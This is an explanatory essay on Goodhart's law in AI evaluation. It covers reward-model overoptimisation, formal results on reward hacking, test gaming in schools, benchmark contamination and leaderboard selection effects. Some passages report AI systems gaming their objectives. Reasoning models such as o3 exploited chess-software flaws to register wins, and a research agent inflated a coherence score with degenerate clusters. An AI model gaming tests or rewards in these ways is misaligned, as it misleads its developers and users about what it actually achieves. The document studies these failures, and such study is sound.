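So far the regulator has only chosen among candidates. When it changes them instead, a correlation that was good enough for choosing may fail. For example, even if wedding ring sales correlate with births, changing ring sales would not control the number of births.

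Answer length can also fail as a proxy in this way. Gao and colleagues suppose that informative answers tend to be both longer and better. Picking the longest of several existing answers will then tend to yield a more informative one, but training a model to write longer answers won't make them more informative.

Manheim and Garrabrant describe three places where the regulator can intervene. One is the metric itself, as when a teacher changes the grades. Another is an intermediate step between the goal and the metric. In a programming benchmark, that step is the patch, which a model uses its skill to write and which then passes or fails. If the model's training data contained the correct patch, it can pass regardless of its skill, so its results on those tasks no longer measure that skill. This contamination is therefore a causal failure as well as a breach of test security.

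The third place to intervene is a shared cause of the goal and the metric. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who trains pupils in general test-taking skills, which raises their marks on two tests but weakens the correlation between them. Desai and colleagues found that AI benchmarks with the same answer format tend to rank models similarly. If all developers trained their models thoroughly on that format, the models would no longer differ in how well they handle it, and the rankings would probably agree less. The models might still be better than before, but the old correlation would no longer be a guide to how much further training on the format would help.

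A regulator can cause this kind of failure even if it understands the system perfectly. For example, if someone uses an accurate map of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills, the windmills will slow the wind.

*AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes a research agent that had to build a hierarchy of clusters and was scored on coherence, roughly how well the items in each cluster belonged together. The agent raised its score by enlarging the codebook, which made the clusters finer. But deep levels of the hierarchy shrank to single-item clusters, and the result was unusable. The developers limited the number of levels and added a measure of usability. Even so, none of 15 runs, with more than 150 iterations in all, met all three criteria for a usable hierarchy at once. The researchers concluded that the criteria conflicted, so better tuning would not have helped.

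### Adversarial: other people's goals

Manheim and Garrabrant's adversarial type covers cases in which another party responds to the metric. In what they call adversarial misalignment, that party already has its own goal and knows which metric the regulator will use. Suppose a buyer always takes the top model on a leaderboard where voters slightly prefer flattering answers, and a vendor earns more when users chat for longer. The vendor can choose to submit only models that both flatter users and prolong conversations. The two traits may be unrelated across all possible models, but they now occur together in the models that reach the top, so the buyer's choice serves the vendor's goal.

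In a cobra effect, the regulator creates the problem by offering a reward. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. The contractors in Texarkana who taught pupils the test answers fit this pattern. So does an AI case cited in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025). Researchers told reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 to win against a chess engine. Once the models inferred that the engine was too strong to beat by legal play, they often exploited flaws in the chess software to register a win.

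*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful. Manheim and Garrabrant's own account partly supports this, since an adversary may cause the failure through any of the other three mechanisms and the label doesn't specify which. For instance, a developer that publishes only the best of many submissions exploits regressional error on purpose. Knowing that a failure is adversarial still helps in choosing a remedy, because an opponent, unlike noise, adapts when a tester changes the test.

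### The reward-model curve

True quality is expensive to measure, so few people can track how it changes as optimisation increases. In 2022, Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a large reward model of 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and treated its scores as true quality. They used those scores to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, as proxies. Then they optimised against the proxies and tracked both the proxy scores and the large model's scores.

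One of their methods was best-of-n sampling. The chatbot writes n answers to a prompt, the proxy scores them, and the top answer wins. A larger n means more pressure. To put this on a common scale, Gao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the optimised choice of answers has moved from the original one:

KL = Σ P(x)·log(P(x)/Q(x))

Here Q(x) is the probability of answer x before optimisation and P(x) is the probability afterwards. KL is zero if nothing has changed. If a model used to pick among 100 answers at random and now always gives the same one, that answer has become 100 times as likely and KL is log 100, or about 4.6. All logarithms here are natural. For best-of-n sampling, KL is log n − (n − 1)/n, so it grows slowly with n.

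With d as the square root of KL, the true quality followed the curve

quality = d(α − βd)

where quality is zero for the original model. The constant α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how quickly the gains turn into losses. The peak is at d = α/(2β), and quality is back to zero at twice that distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, quality peaks at d = 5 and returns to zero at d = 10. The table shows how many answers best-of-n sampling would need to get there.

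| Answers per prompt (n) | KL | d | Quality if α = 1 and β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| About 200 billion | 25 | 5 | 2.5 (peak) |
| About 7 × 10⁴³ | 100 | 10 | 0 |

These values of α and β only illustrate the shape. Gao and colleagues used at most 60,000 answers and saw quality rise and then fall within that range, so β was larger relative to α for some of their proxies than in this example. Bigger reward models had a smaller β and so withstood more optimization. More training data also helped.

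Simple regressional error cannot explain the fall in quality, because if normally distributed noise were the only problem, true quality would always rise with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues attribute the β term mostly to extremal failure, which occurs as the chosen answers become unlike those the reward model was trained on. They infer the regressional loss from how much faster the proxy score rises at first than the true score. Kwa and colleagues offer a compatible explanation for why quality fell even though reward models appear to have light tails: the errors were probably not independent of true quality.

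Reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself in many small steps, followed a different curve, d(α − β log d). It needed far more KL for the same change in quality, so a value of d that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for another. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model. Like Gao and colleagues, it measured true quality with a model, in this case GPT-4, rather than with people. Gao and colleagues expected no adversarial effects because their systems were too weak to produce them, and they warned that the curve might fail for more capable systems.

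### When a proxy cannot be hacked

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) proves that if a system can behave in enough different ways, a proxy can almost never be simpler than the goal without sometimes being misleading.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A proxy is hackable if it ranks one policy above another while the true reward ranks them the opposite way, and unhackable otherwise. The theorem assumes a finite number of situations and actions, with rewards that depend only on the current step, not earlier history. It also assumes that the available policies include an "open set", which roughly means some policy together with every slight variation of its probabilities. Under these conditions, if a proxy is unhackable and neither it nor the true reward rates all the policies as equally good, the two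 must rank all the policies identically.

For example, suppose the worst, middle and best policies have true values of 0, 4 and 10, and the proxy gives them 0, 6 and 10. The proxy ranks these three correctly, but it misranks a policy that tosses a coin at the start and then follows either the best or the worst. That policy averages 5 on both scales, so the proxy ranks it below the middle policy (5 against 6), while the true reward ranks it above (5 against 4). Skalse and colleagues show that the conclusion also holds for policies that do not mix in this way, and that considering only policies that are close to the best or nearly deterministic does not avoid the problem.

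With a finite list of policies, by contrast, there is always an unhackable proxy that neither copies the true ranking exactly nor treats all the policies as equally good, as long as at least two of them lead to different behaviour. There is not always one that is simpler than the goal, meaning that it drops some of the goal's distinctions and adds none. Suppose a robot either cleans or does not clean each of three equally important rooms. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable. One that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A buyer comparing twenty finished models has a finite list, but a developer adjusting a model's probabilities during training does not.

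The theorem doesn't establish how bad the misranking is or whether training will find it. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict and stress that a hackable proxy is "far from a guarantee of hacking". The definition even counts policies that score low on the proxy but very high on the true reward, such as a dishwashing robot that happens to solve climate change, though training for dishwashing would be unlikely to find one. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) sets out a looser definition by Laidlaw and colleagues. Under this definition, a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy is hackable only if fully optimising it leaves the system worse than that reference policy. This is closer to what a developer wants to know, and many proxies that fail the strict test would pass this one.

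### Can anyone locate the breaking point in advance?

Maier and colleagues argue that the point where optimisation turns harmful "cannot be located ex ante", and that developers of general-purpose AI therefore need a principled limit on optimisation. They begin by observing that training never fully achieves its objective and that no formal objective fully captures what the developer wants, so some discrepancy between proxy and goal is certain.

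*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) showed mathematically that normally distributed discrepancies between a proxy and its goal produce only a weak Goodhart's law. If the discrepancy instead follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, proxy and goal become negatively correlated among the top scores. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extended the analysis to discrepancies that depend on the goal, and added a benign case in which optimisation remains useful. Maier and colleagues, who discuss both papers, argue that because human intentions can't be written as a formula, nobody can know the tail of the discrepancy or which case applies. They consider the harmful case a plausible default.

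The argument is sound for someone who has only the proxy, since proxy scores alone cannot show how far they are from the truth. But developers can usually also draw on people who, even if they cannot write down what makes an answer good, can judge particular answers and so estimate true quality at several levels of optimisation pressure. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n curve using results up to n = 1,000 and then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Extrapolating in this way can locate the breaking point before the system reaches it, but only after some optimisation has been done.

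Such forecasts work only if there are signs of the failures in the range that people have checked. In the scoring bug example, a developer who tests 100 candidates has a 90% chance of never seeing the bug. In that case, true quality would appear to rise smoothly with more selection, and the data would contain no sign of the later fall. Maier and colleagues' argument is strongest for rare, severe errors of this kind.

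Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, challenge the claim more directly, with a limit that a developer can calculate before training. In their simplified model, answer quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the reward model learns from C comparisons between answers. They proved that the gain in quality cannot exceed

σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pC)})

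where K is the KL budget and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Beyond a K of roughly log(pC), a larger budget buys almost no improvement and risks over-optimisation. The formula also shows how slowly extra data helps. If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 roughly doubles the useful budget but raises the possible gain by only about 40%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted growth using a 70-billion-parameter model in place of human judges. The prediction fitted well for reward models of three sizes, though a slightly different curve fitted about equally well for the smallest. The formula gives a rule for how the budget should grow with the data, but it is still a long way from giving a stopping point for a commercial system, because nobody knows p for real prompts, real quality may not be normally distributed, and Aouad and colleagues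 leave tests with human preferences to future work.

In some cases, one can set a safe limit without knowing about the tails. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proves that if the proxy is within ε of the true value for every available option, choosing the option with the highest proxy score loses at most 2ε. Suppose a buyer knows that each of twenty models' scores is within 3 points of its true value, and the top score is 80. The top model's true value is at least 77, and no other model's is more than 83, so the buyer loses at most 6 points. But the bound must hold for every option, including those that only optimisation would find, and a small error on tested examples does not guarantee that.

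Optimising a proxy also often works in practice. Skalse and colleagues wrote in 2022 that developers who trained on human preferences had so far usually been able to avoid reward hacking with some care. They cite an experiment by Pan and colleagues, who deliberately built imperfect proxies for nine settings and found reward hacking in five but not in the other four. Chatbots trained on human feedback are useful products, although every reward model has errors.

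The KL penalty that developers use to keep a model close to its starting point during training cannot fully explain this success, though it is a common explanation. Kwa and colleagues show that if the proxy's scores are heavy-tailed, some policies get an arbitrarily high average score with almost no KL divergence from the starting model, by producing an extremely overrated answer on rare occasions. This result does not require independence. It does not show that training will find such policies, and a search on one open reward model suggested that training could not reach them. Using the best input that the search found just 1% of the time would have required a KL of 13.35 and raised the average score by less than 0.03.

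So the claim by Maier and colleagues is too strong as a general rule. A developer can't find the breaking point from the proxy alone, but can sometimes estimate or bound it with outside measurements and assumptions about the errors. Their view that the harmful case is the default also depends on discrepancies in general-purpose systems having thick tails, which they argue is probable but do not measure. They propose stopping the optimisation early or restricting the model's capacity, but if the breaking point can't be located, a developer can't tell whether a given limit comes before it.

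Stopping early can also sacrifice a lot of reward. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested a cautious stopping rule in small simulated environments. The rule prevented the fall in true reward every time, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. It gave up less when the proxy was close to the true reward, but a developer would have to establish that separately.

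Another option is to keep optimising but update the proxy with new human judgements along the way. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting reinforcement learning into k rounds, each with a new reward model, would raise the final quality by β·d·log k if their curve held in every round, though the regressional loss would remain.

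## Gaming a test compared with getting better at what it tests

Optimising for a score often improves what it measures. Training against a reward model usually makes a chatbot's answers better before it makes them worse, and pupils who study for an exam usually learn something. So when someone deliberately raises a score, the rise may come from gaming, real improvement or both.

### What counts as gaming

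Read literally, the definition of gaming as raising a score without a matching rise in the construct includes correcting some measurement errors. Suppose a pupil understands 80% of a course but scores 60% because she can't read the small print on the exam paper. With glasses, she scores 80%. Her understanding hasn't changed, so the definition counts this as gaming, even though the glasses only removed an error. If she then buys the answers and scores 95%, she has gamed the exam.

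The difference is in the gap S − Q, where S is her score and Q is the score an error-free test would give her. The gap was −20 points before the glasses, 0 with them, and +15 once she had the answers. An action counts as gaming if it pushes this gap well above zero or widens an existing gap. Her motives don't matter, but the construct does, because Q changes with the claim people make about the score.

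In schools, many cases fall between honest study and cheating. Educational testing specialist Daniel Koretz lists seven kinds of test preparation: working more effectively, teaching more, working harder, reallocation, alignment, coaching and cheating (quoted in Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018, *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*). People who favour high-stakes tests hope for the first three. Reallocation, or moving teaching time towards the material on the test, is much harder to judge.

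Suppose a course has 100 topics and the exam always covers the same 20. The pupils know 50 topics, including 10 of those 20, so they score 50%. Their teacher then covers the 10 missing exam topics and drops 10 others. The score rises to 100%, but the pupils still know only 50 topics. If the teacher instead finds extra hours and drops nothing, they know 60, so their knowledge of the course rises by 10 points while their score rises by 50. In both cases, the score accurately reflects what the pupils know of the 20 topics but badly overstates what they know of the course. Koretz made the same point in Education Week (2008) by comparing a test to a political poll, which is useful only if the small sample represents everyone else.

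### Paying for the part that can be measured

Teachers drop untested topics because they have limited time and earn rewards for only some of their work. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) presents an economic model of this problem, in which an employer pays an agent who divides effort among several tasks.

Suppose the agent splits 10 units of effort between work the employer can measure (a) and work the employer can't (b). The result is worth √(ab), so the job needs both. An even split gives √(5 × 5) = 5. If the employer pays only for a, the agent puts all 10 units into a, and the result is worth √(10 × 0) = 0.

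Even a tiny bonus for the measured work leads the agent to put all their effort into it, because they find both kinds of work equally tiring. With a fixed wage, the agent has no reason to prefer either task and is willing to split their effort as the employer asks. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage is the best contract of this kind whenever the job is worthless without the unmeasured work.

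Their proof assumes that people do some work without incentive pay and that the unmeasured work is indispensable. If the result were instead worth the sum of the measured and unmeasured work, a bonus that raised total effort from 10 units to 14 would gain the employer 4. They conclude more generally that incentives for one task should get weaker as the tasks competing with it get harder to measure.

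The collapse to zero also depends on the agent caring only about pay and effort. If the agent cares about the result too, and maximises √(ab) + p·a, where p is the bonus per unit of a, a larger bonus still reduces the value of the result, but gradually. The value is then 5/√(1 + p²), which is 4.5 for a bonus of 0.5, 3.5 for a bonus of 1 and 2.2 for a bonus of 2.

Holmstrom and Milgrom use the model to explain why home renovation contracts rarely reward finishing on time, although commercial building contracts often do. Commercial buyers can specify and check the quality of the work, so a builder who hurries can't easily cut corners. Holmstrom and Milgrom concede another plausible explanation, that homeowners often change the design, which would void such a clause.

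An employer can keep incentives weak by paying a fixed wage, but nobody sets an AI developer's incentives this way. The maker of a coding benchmark has little control over how much customers and investors care about the benchmark. The advice to keep incentives weak is more useful to people who decide how much weight a score gets, such as procurement officers choosing between models.

### When a scoring rule can induce real effort

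In the √(ab) example, the unmeasured work has no effect on anything the employer can observe. Kleinberg and Raghavan study a more hopeful case, in which the desired effort raises several measures at once. A teacher grades pupils on a test and on homework. Each unit of effort spent studying adds 2 points to each score. A unit spent cheating on the test adds 3 points to the test score only, and a unit spent copying homework answers from the internet adds 3 points to the homework score only.

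If only the test counts, a unit of cheating adds 3 points to the final grade and a unit of studying adds 2, so cheating is the better choice. If the test and the other graded work count equally, a unit of studying still adds 2 points, but a unit of cheating or copying adds only 1.5. This simple version assumes that effort never has diminishing returns, and in it studying is the best choice as long as the test makes up between a third and two thirds of the grade.

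Whether such a weighting exists depends on how much effort a pupil needs to get the same marks without studying. To match one unit of studying, a pupil needs 2/3 of a unit of cheating and 2/3 of a unit of copying, or 4/3 units in all, which is more effort than studying takes. If cheating and copying each added 5 points per unit, the pupil would need only 2/5 + 2/5 = 4/5 of a unit and could use the remaining effort to raise both marks further, so no weighting could make studying worthwhile.

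Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this holds generally. If the agent can replace the desired effort with other actions that together take less effort, without lowering any measure, no scoring rule that rewards higher marks will induce the desired effort. If no such replacement exists, a weighted sum of the measures is enough. The evaluator has to know how much each action contributes to each measure, which is a demanding requirement. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) also considers agents who don't fully know the scoring rule, and shows that finding a suitable rule can be computationally difficult even when they do.

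### Audit tests

None of this shows how much of an observed gain is real. To estimate that, testers can use an audit test, which is a second, low-stakes test of the same construct. If pupils have learned more, they should do better on both tests. If they have only prepared for the first, their scores on the second should rise less, and the difference between the two gains is an estimate of the inflation.

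Kentucky became a standard case in the 1990s, when the state rewarded or penalised schools largely according to changes in their results on a new set of tests called KIRIS. The tests consisted partly of practical tasks, which reformers hoped would be worth teaching to. *Ky. Test Scores Up as KIRIS Criticism Lingers* (White, 1997) reported gains in every subject in elementary, middle and high schools. But the teachers whom Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996) surveyed for *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* credited the early gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the tests than to better knowledge or skills.

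In a 1998 RAND study, *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System*, Koretz and Barron compared the gains with outside evidence to find out how much of them reflected real learning. Koretz later told Education Week that researchers had found some of the most serious examples of score inflation in Kentucky.

Kentucky's pupils may still have improved. Fourth-graders there also gained in reading between 1994 and 1998 on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test with low stakes for schools. The gain was disputed for a time because some pupils with disabilities had not taken the 1998 test. *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* (Hoff, 1999) reports that a researcher compared the excluded pupils with similar ones who had taken the state's reading test, and concluded that the gain was as large as first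 reported.

*Two Watches*, a working paper by reardon, Ho and Min (2026), compared trends on state tests with NAEP trends across many states between 2009 and 2024. State scores rose faster by about 0.05 standard deviations every two years, roughly enough to move an average pupil from the 50th to the 52nd percentile. Two earlier studies it cites found a difference of 0.08. An audit of a single state is much less certain than these averages. The reliability of a two-year NAEP trend was only 0.49, so about half of the variation between measured trends was error.

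Results on two tests may also differ without any gaming, because the tests cover different content. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* raised this objection to *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, a RAND study. The Texas test followed the state's curriculum and NAEP did not, so larger gains on the Texas test were to be expected. Reardon and colleagues also list differences in content among the possible explanations for their result.

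Koretz replies that a test can match the curriculum perfectly and still produce inflated scores if teachers neglect whatever it leaves out, such as the 80 untested topics in the earlier example. Each argument is right about a different kind of audit. An audit that covers those 80 topics can reveal inflation, but results from an audit of a different course may only reflect the difference between the courses. Testers of AI models can match the original test more closely by writing new questions of the same kind.

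### Practising the format and training on the task

Developers can prepare a model for a benchmark without showing it the questions. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) uses "training on the test task" to mean any use of knowledge about a test during training, except training on the test data itself. For example, a developer might add many multiple-choice questions to the training data, or choose the data mixture that gives the best benchmark scores.

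Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models, which developers have not yet trained to act as chatbots. Among models trained with the same amount of computation, those from after November 2023 scored about 7 percentage points higher than older ones on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They then gave every model the same extra training, with about 100,000 multiple-choice examples for MMLU and 600,000 maths examples for GSM8K. The newer models' lead shrank to half a point on each benchmark, too little to distinguish from zero.

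On MMLU, much of the newer models' lead came from practice with the format. When the researchers asked the same questions without listing the options, and counted the option each model rated as the most probable continuation as its answer, the newer models led by only 0.8 points. ARC and HellaSwag normally don't list the options. Listing them increased the newer models' lead from 0.1 to 12.0 points on ARC and from 1.2 to 11.4 points on HellaSwag. Memorised answers are unlikely to explain these changes, since the questions stayed the same.

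The older models hadn't practised the test's format, so their scores understated what they knew. Practising the format isn't gaming if it only corrects this. But anyone who concluded from MMLU that the newer models knew much more was wrong, because only the newer models had practised. Practice would become gaming if a model learned, say, that the longest option is usually right, because its score would then overstate what it knew.

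The maths result is different because a model that has trained on 600,000 maths problems and can then solve new ones has learned to solve such problems. Its GSM8K score is therefore a fair measure of school maths, but it is misleading as evidence that the developer has found a better general training method or that the model reasons better in other areas. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues say such training is "not a malpractice" and compare it to runners training at altitude for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. The organisers let everyone do this, and the researchers similarly propose giving every model the same preparation before a test.

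The extra training can't have hidden all the real differences between models, because models trained with more computation still scored higher afterwards. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the effect may be quite different today.

Searching the training data for test questions won't reveal this kind of preparation. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and similar meaning. Such a search can find copied or reworded questions, but a training set could pass it and still consist entirely of tasks designed to resemble the test.

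### Pleasing raters and writing policies for an index

If a developer learns that voters on Chatbot Arena like a warm tone and neat formatting, and trains its model to provide them, people really do prefer the new model, and its higher rank is an accurate measure of that preference. But if buyers take the rank to mean that the answers are more often correct, and fact-checkers find as many errors as before, the entire gain is misleading to those buyers. Most real cases are mixed, since a clear layout also helps people understand a correct answer.

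Combining measures may partly remedy gaming. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's example, a restaurant on a review site can pay for good reviews or pay people to check in as visitors, but better food will raise both ratings and visits. A leaderboard could similarly combine votes with accuracy checks, so that a developer gains more from better answers than from merely charming ones.

A buyer who wants to know how good a model is can ignore the developer's motives, because test answers that end up in the training data by accident inflate the score as much as answers added deliberately. Motives matter to the people running a leaderboard, who have to decide whether to ban a developer or only correct its score, and whether to expect further attempts to game the test (the adversarial form of Goodhart's law).

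Intent matters more when an index grades a company's safety policy. Suppose an index awards points for publishing the conditions under which a company would halt a dangerous project, and two companies publish the same text. One has decided who would give the order and means to follow the policy, while the other copied the index's wording to collect the points. Both deserve the points if the index measures disclosure. If it is presented as a measure of safety practice, the second company's score is probably inflated. Nobody can check this on the day of publication, because the policy is a promise about the future. Until the conditions arise, evidence of the company's intent is one of the few things graders can use.

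A company's intent doesn't reliably predict whether it will follow its published policy. A company that meant to keep its policy may abandon it when a competitor takes the lead, and staff may insist on following a policy that their company published only for the score. Graders can look for preparations that a company would need in order to keep its promise, such as a budget, a named decision-maker and records of rehearsals. A company that only wants a good score would have to fake each of these separately, and may eventually find it easier to do the work.

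## How developers' choices raise published scores

Before a company publishes a benchmark score, its staff decide what to train the model on, which version to submit and what software to test it with. Each of these decisions can raise the score without improving the model, and outsiders can rarely see how the company made them.

### How test items get into training data

Developers train models on text from the web, and most public benchmarks are on the web too, often with their answers. Contamination, where benchmark material ends up in the training data, can therefore happen without any intent to cheat. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual precautions, which are to remove any text that shares long runs of words with a benchmark or that a similarity measure rates as close to it. Neither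 filter catches all the benchmark material.

A small leak of test data into training may be enough to raise a model's score. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers added copies of the test set of MATH, a mathematics benchmark, to the training data of small models. A single copy brought the models' error below the lowest level that the researchers estimated could be reached by training on clean data, even with unlimited computing power. Further training on fresh text diluted the effect. The largest model had only 344 million parameters, so the numbers may differ for commercial models.

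Outsiders usually can't search a company's training data, so they look for traces in the model's behaviour. One method measures how probable the model finds the text of the test. For a text of c characters, the measure is

(1/c) Σ log p(xᵢ | everything before xᵢ)

where each xᵢ is a word or part of a word. Models tend to give higher probabilities to text they have seen, but they also do so for text that is merely predictable. Another method gives the model the first half of a question and checks whether it can write the second half, although the first half may contain enough clues for a good guess. A third avoids both problems by testing the model on new questions of the same kind.

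### What fresh questions showed

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at the data company Scale AI, used the third method on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They had people write 1,205 new problems in the same style without help from AI, and kept this new set, called GSM1k, private.

The comparison only works if the new problems are no harder than the old ones. Zhang and colleagues matched the number of steps in the solutions and the size of the answers. They showed people four old problems and one new one, and people picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In a separate check, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems in 15 minutes, and 4.36 new ones.

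Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems. Almost every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse, while the leading models of the time scored about the same on both sets. Even the affected models had learned some maths. Phi-2's score dropped by 6%, but it still solved more than half of the new problems.

Memorised questions probably explain only part of the drops. Models that assigned higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. One of the models with the largest drops, a version of Mistral trained with a reward model, assigned the text a relatively low probability. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this model may have learned the solutions through the reward model. They also suggest that some developers save many versions of a model during training and choose the one that scores best on the benchmark, which is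 possible without training on any test questions.

Contamination has persisted since GSM1k came out in 2024. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a more direct way to detect it. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models then wrote other questions from the same test, with the right answers, although none of these were in the input. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, even reproduced the misspelling "examble" from one programming problem.

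The researchers tested this on four public base models and 20 benchmarks, and counted a question as leaked only if the question, any answer options and the reference answer all matched. ERNIE reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 80.1% of GSM8K, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1% and 0.8%. The method can produce false alarms. For example, all four models reproduced 12% to 15% of WinoGrande, whose sentences come in pairs that differ by one word, so a model that has seen one sentence can guess the other. The method can also miss leaks, because a model may have memorised a question without writing it out during the test.

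The researchers then recalculated each model's scores with every leaked question marked wrong. ERNIE's average over the benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last of the four models. This adjusted score is a worst case, not an estimate of ability. On GSM8K, 80.1% of the questions were marked wrong, so ERNIE could have scored at most 19.9%. It scored 17.2%, down from 91.2%, which means it solved about 86% of the questions that the researchers had not found to be leaked, though it may have memorised some of those too. If ERNIE could have solved about 70% of the leaked questions it answered correctly without having seen them beforehand, it would still rank first, even against the other three models' unadjusted scores. Testing it on a fresh set of questions like GSM1k could show how well it does on questions it has not seen.

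Hidden tests can leak too. In Terminal-Bench 4.0, models carry out tasks on a computer's command line, and automatic tests that the models can't see check the results. When researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to list its instructions for a task about writing a harmony in the style of Bach, it included the exact vocal ranges that the hidden tests check, which the task never mentions. While solving tasks normally, the model stated apparent hidden rules in 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. An automatic judge counted these cases. Models can sometimes guess a rule, since vocal ranges are also in music textbooks, so a misspelling copied from the tests is stronger evidence of a leak.

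### Testing 27 variants and publishing one

A company can also raise its score by choosing which model to submit. Chatbot Arena scores models by having people vote between pairs of anonymous answers. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data from two million of these comparisons and found that some companies had privately tested many unreleased variants there and could publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4 in April 2025.

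Even if all 27 variants were equally good, their scores would differ by chance. The best of 27 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's score would be about two standard errors too high. (This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law.) How many points that comes to depends on the number of votes:

1. With n votes against equally strong opponents, the share of votes won has a standard error of 0.5/√n. For 3,000 votes this is 0.9 percentage points.
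2. Near even odds, one percentage point is worth about 7 points on the Arena scale, so the standard error is about 6.3 points.
3. The best of 27 equal variants would therefore score about 13 points too high. With 1,000 votes per variant, it would score about 22 points too high.

Singh and colleagues tried a small version of this on the real leaderboard. They submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of error of about 21 points. Four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

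LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the gap between the identical copies is within the expected statistical noise. That is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that publishes only its best result benefits from that noise. LMArena's objection to the size of the effect is stronger. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain from private testing and reported about 100 points for 10 variants in one part of their paper and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. LMArena points out that the result depends on how much the researchers assume the variants differ. Its own estimate is 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes each. The calculation above gives 14 for the same case, but it ignores ties between answers, which would lower the figure.

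LMArena also says that the error disappears as users cast new votes after the release, but it shrinks slowly if the leaderboard pools old and new votes. An error of 13 points after 3,000 votes would still be about 8 points after another 2,000. The error is largest at launch, when most of the press coverage appears. For companies that had tested more than 10 variants at once, LMArena said it would mark a model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes.

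If the variants really differ, the company also gains by finding the one that voters like best. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on LMArena's side of the dispute, argues that this isn't a bias, because helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. The argument holds as long as people read the score as a measure of what Arena voters prefer. But a company that submits only one model is still at a disadvantage against one that has picked the best of 27. LMArena says that any company may test as many variants as its capacity allows, under a policy it published in March 2024. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic labs and concluded that only some developers knew of the option. Both sides have an interest in the dispute, since LMArena runs the leaderboard and several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on it.

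### What the 112% refers to

Singh and colleagues also argue that companies with many models on the leaderboard benefit from collecting more of the questions users ask. In January 2025, users repeated 7.3% of the previous month's questions word for word. To estimate how much such data helps, the researchers trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, using Arena data for 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples. They compared each version with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 questions taken from the Arena. GPT-4o judged the answers.

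The version without Arena data won 23.5% of these comparisons and the version with the most won 49.9%. The second figure is 112% higher than the first, which the paper's abstract reports as a relative gain of "up to 112%". This is a gain in win rate on these comparisons, not in Arena score, and it has nothing to do with private testing. Reiter's *Even good leaderboards may not be useful, because they are gamed* mistakenly says that the data can double Arena scores. If a model's score rose from 1,200 to 2,400, the new version would be expected to beat the old one a thousand times for every loss.

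LMArena is right that no human voted in this experiment. ArenaHard rankings correlate closely with Arena rankings (98.6%), but that correlation comes from models that had not been trained to raise their scores, and it may be weaker for models that have. The experiment still shows that the gain was narrow, since the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%.

### The Llama 4 that voters saw

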